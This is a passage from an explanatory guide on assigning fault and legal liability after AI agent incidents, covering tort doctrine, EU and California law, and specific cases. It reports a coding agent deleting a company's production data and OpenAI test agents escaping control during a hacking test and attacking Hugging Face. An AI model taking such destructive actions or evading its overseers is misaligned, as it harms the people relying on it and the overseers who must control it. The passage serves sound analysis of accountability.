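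Companies can share a bad habit in the same way. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. An investigator should therefore ask what a competent company would have done, and then whether that would have been good enough.

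| Replace | With | What is known about the PocketOS deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Other models of similar ability | Nobody has published a replay |
| Crane | A developer at another small company | Many might have made the same token, since Railway's page did not make the right choice obvious |
| Cursor | Another maker of coding agents | No basis for comparison until Cursor discloses its approval settings and log |
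| Railway | Another cloud host | Railway's own website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion |

Railway's row is based on the company's own actions, not its competitors'. Railway had already recognised accidental deletion as a danger and built a remedy for one of the two ways to delete a volume. Compared with a survey of other cloud hosts, this is stronger evidence that Railway could have done better. It does not show that anyone there was reckless, because customers' scripts relied on the API deleting volumes immediately.

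### When one company is mainly at fault

Investigators who distrust simple explanations can make the opposite mistake and spread the causes evenly. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three bugs in the systems that run its models had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September.

The earliest bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were affected. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

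Anthropic introduced the other two problems on 25 August. A faulty server setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. A change to how the software selects the next word exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The bug could make the software drop the most probable word.

An integrator whose coding agent began to make odd mistakes that month had no direct way to find out why. Its log would have shown the usual model name, since the model had not changed. Rerunning a failed task might have sent it to a healthy server, where it would have succeeded. The integrator could reasonably have suspected its own prompt or concluded that the mistakes were due to chance.

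Anthropic had trouble finding the bugs too. Its tests did not show the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between hardware platforms, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported.

A report on a failure caused by one of these bugs should name Anthropic as mainly at fault. Anthropic had made the changes, and only it could see which server had handled a request or correct the routing and settings. Google also contributed to one of the three bugs, because it supplied the compiler. Customers could have limited the damage by testing their agents' output. But dividing the cause equally among the model provider, integrator and deployer would have directed two-thirds of the attention to companies that could not fix the fault.

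*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to each company's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. On all four, Anthropic's share of responsibility for the August bugs is far larger than its customers'. In the PocketOS incident, neither Crane nor Railway has the larger share on all four, because Crane controlled the file containing the token but did not know what the token could do, whereas Railway knew what it could do but not where he had stored it.

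Reed and colleagues, writing about regulated businesses such as banks, would keep the business that uses the agent primarily responsible. They add that this business may not know about a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential or is unaware of it, or because the risk arises only when several companies' technologies interact.

A deployer can owe its customers an explanation even when it was not at fault. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) calls this *strict moral answerability*. On this view, a person who sets an agent to work is answerable for what it does because they had a chance to take precautions beforehand. Crane acted much as this view would require when he spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings. He owed them an explanation and help whether or not he was to blame for the deletion.

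Baum and colleagues also distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, each of which points to a different responsible party. If PocketOS had written a rule that covered only git commands, that would be a failure of specification by PocketOS. If Cursor's scaffolding had dropped the rule before it reached the model, that would be a failure of translation. If the model had received a clear rule against deleting data and not followed it, that would be a failure of compliance, and Anthropic would bear more of the responsibility. If someone had overlooked signs of similar behaviour in earlier logs, that would be a failure of inspection.

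### How the law divides a loss

Courts have to translate such judgements into amounts of compensation. Under *comparative fault*, a court assigns each party a percentage of the fault and reduces the claimant's compensation by the claimant's own share. These percentages divide payment by fault and do not measure how much of the harm each party caused.

Suppose a deployer loses $100,000, and a court puts 20% of the fault on the deployer, 30% on the integrator and 50% on the tool supplier. The deployer can recover $80,000. If liability is *several*, the integrator owes $30,000 and the tool supplier $50,000. If it is *joint and several*, the deployer can collect the whole $80,000 from either company, which can then seek a contribution from the other. The difference matters most when one company cannot pay. If the integrator is bankrupt, the deployer receives $50,000 under several liability, but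 can still collect $80,000 from the tool supplier under joint and several liability.

California uses both rules. Defendants are generally jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share for pain and suffering. These rules may never matter to a company like PocketOS, because software contracts often cap what a supplier has to pay, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

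#### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that a court judging whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release.

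Under the directive, if a defective component makes the whole product defective, the claimant can also sue the component's manufacturer, who can be jointly and severally liable with the product's manufacturer. Components include digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, so a model that Cursor calls over the internet could well count. Railway's hosting probably would not be a component of Cursor, which works without it. A component maker can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. A model provider might use this defence if the integrator's scaffolding lacked an approval step.

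Its rules on evidence may matter most for AI agents. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

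This makes staying silent less advantageous for companies, because a refusal to disclose would count against them in court. However, the duty covers only evidence that a company still has, so a court cannot order a company to produce an agent's trace that it never kept. The claimant would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases.

The directive would not have helped PocketOS even if it had applied in April. Only individuals can claim under it, and it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used professionally. A person whose agent deleted the family photographs, for example, could have a claim.

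#### Who answers for an autonomous system

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which rules out the "rogue" explanation as a defence. They can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other parties. In a lawsuit over PocketOS, for example, Cursor could not argue that the agent had acted alone, but it could argue that Railway should have offered an undo period.

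Air Canada tried a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

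Moffatt claimed against Air Canada, the company he had dealt with, and did not need to find out who had supplied the chatbot. This is convenient for a customer, but the decision did not settle how Air Canada and any supplier should share the cost. The case also concerned false information on a website, and the decision does not bind other courts.

Suppliers can face claims as well. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a claim that Workday, which sells AI screening software, had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf, and it refers to Workday, not its software.

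Companies may also find it harder to argue that an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. Blycha and colleagues explain that courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. After widely reported cases like those at Replit and PocketOS, a company that gives an agent access to a production database can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen an unwanted deletion. Whether deployers should be liable even when they took every reasonable precaution is still unsettled.

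### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, in the largest test of liability so far. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, that its culture put growth ahead of safety, and that it misled the public about its safeguards.

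California still has to prove these allegations, and one conflicts with OpenAI's own account. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its August report, OpenAI says an alert inside its own systems led staff to the agents before they found the connection with Hugging Face. Records from the lawsuit may show which version is right.

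California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, restitution, any resulting profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total would depend mainly on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and 80 violations would cost each defendant $200,000. If the court instead counted every customer who received a misleading assurance, the total could be far larger.

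*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied by pointing to its technical report, the independent review it had commissioned and its stronger safeguards. The company added that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified.

The last argument resembles a substitution test, but the relevant question is whether a competent laboratory, having traced a security alert to its hacking test on 27 June, would have let the test continue. Other laboratories' models may also misbehave, but that doesn't answer this question, and under *T.J. Hooper* even a common practice can be negligent.

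Naming one responsible company is easier here than in the PocketOS incident, because OpenAI was the model provider, the integrator and the deployer. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reported on 30 September that the FTC would investigate Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Zweifel-Keegan also lists METR, which had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, among the organisations to be investigated. Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June, alleging that they released a product they knew could harm consumers.

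### Does a no-blame investigation let companies escape?

A company could easily welcome an investigation that blames nobody, because it could express regret, accept a list of contributing factors and pay nothing to the people it harmed. If the report listed thirty factors at four companies, each company could also blame the other three.

Under the international rules for investigating air accidents, the only aim of a safety investigation is to prevent another accident, and any proceedings over blame or liability must be separate. A company that cooperates with the safety investigators can still face a lawsuit, a fine or a prosecution. The separation makes people more likely to admit mistakes to investigators, who will not use the admissions to punish them.

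This is a good answer only if the second process works. In the Tempe case, the safety investigators made recommendations to Uber, but prosecutors charged only the operator. The no-blame report did not cause that result. It left a public record of the company's failings, but it could not make prosecutors act on them.

For AI agents the two processes are not yet separate. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood unredacted transcripts, but California alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. OpenAI may have been more open with METR and Redwood because they could not penalise it, which would support the case for no-blame investigations. It may instead have been more open because it had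 agreed their questions in advance, which would support the objection. Its lawyers may also have limited what it gave the state, as lawyers normally do with an opponent.

The two processes could share some evidence, but not all of it. Logs, permissions and software versions existed before the investigation, and a company should not be able to hide them from a court by handing them to a safety investigator. The case for protecting interviews and the investigator's conclusions is stronger, because they exist only as a result of the investigation. Ferguson's comment that "audit trails tell the real story" also supports making logs available to regulators. Zweifel-Keegan interprets this as a de facto federal standard for detailed, unalterable logs, although no rule yet requires them.

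Protection should not extend to concealment. If a company destroyed records after learning of an incident, or hid a known danger from its customers, that would be a matter for discipline or the courts under just culture. The staff who let a test continue through an honest misjudgement would still be protected, because the company might never learn why they made it if they expected to lose their jobs for explaining it.

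### Questions to answer before naming one party

A report can name one company, or even one person, if the evidence supports it. Before it does, it should answer these questions:

1. **What exactly did this party do or fail to do, and which record shows it?** "User error" is too vague. "An administrator gave this role permission to delete live environments" is specific enough to check.
2. **Would the harm probably have happened anyway?** If so, the report should identify what else was sufficient to cause it.
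3. **What did the party know at the time, and what could it easily have found out?** The answer should come from records made before the harm wherever possible.
4. **Would a competent peer have done the same, and would that have been good enough?** For a model, investigators can answer the first half with replays.
5. **Who else could have prevented the harm or limited it?** The report should explain why their part was smaller, or name them too.
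6. **Did every company receive the same questions?** A party may look most at fault because it kept the best records or was the only one to reply.
7. **Is the finding about cause, responsibility or liability?** A safety report can establish the cause and explain who should answer for it, but a court has to decide who pays.
8. **Could the same harm happen again if somebody replaced this party tomorrow?** If another engineer, model or supplier in the same position could cause it, the report also needs a recommendation for whoever controls that position.
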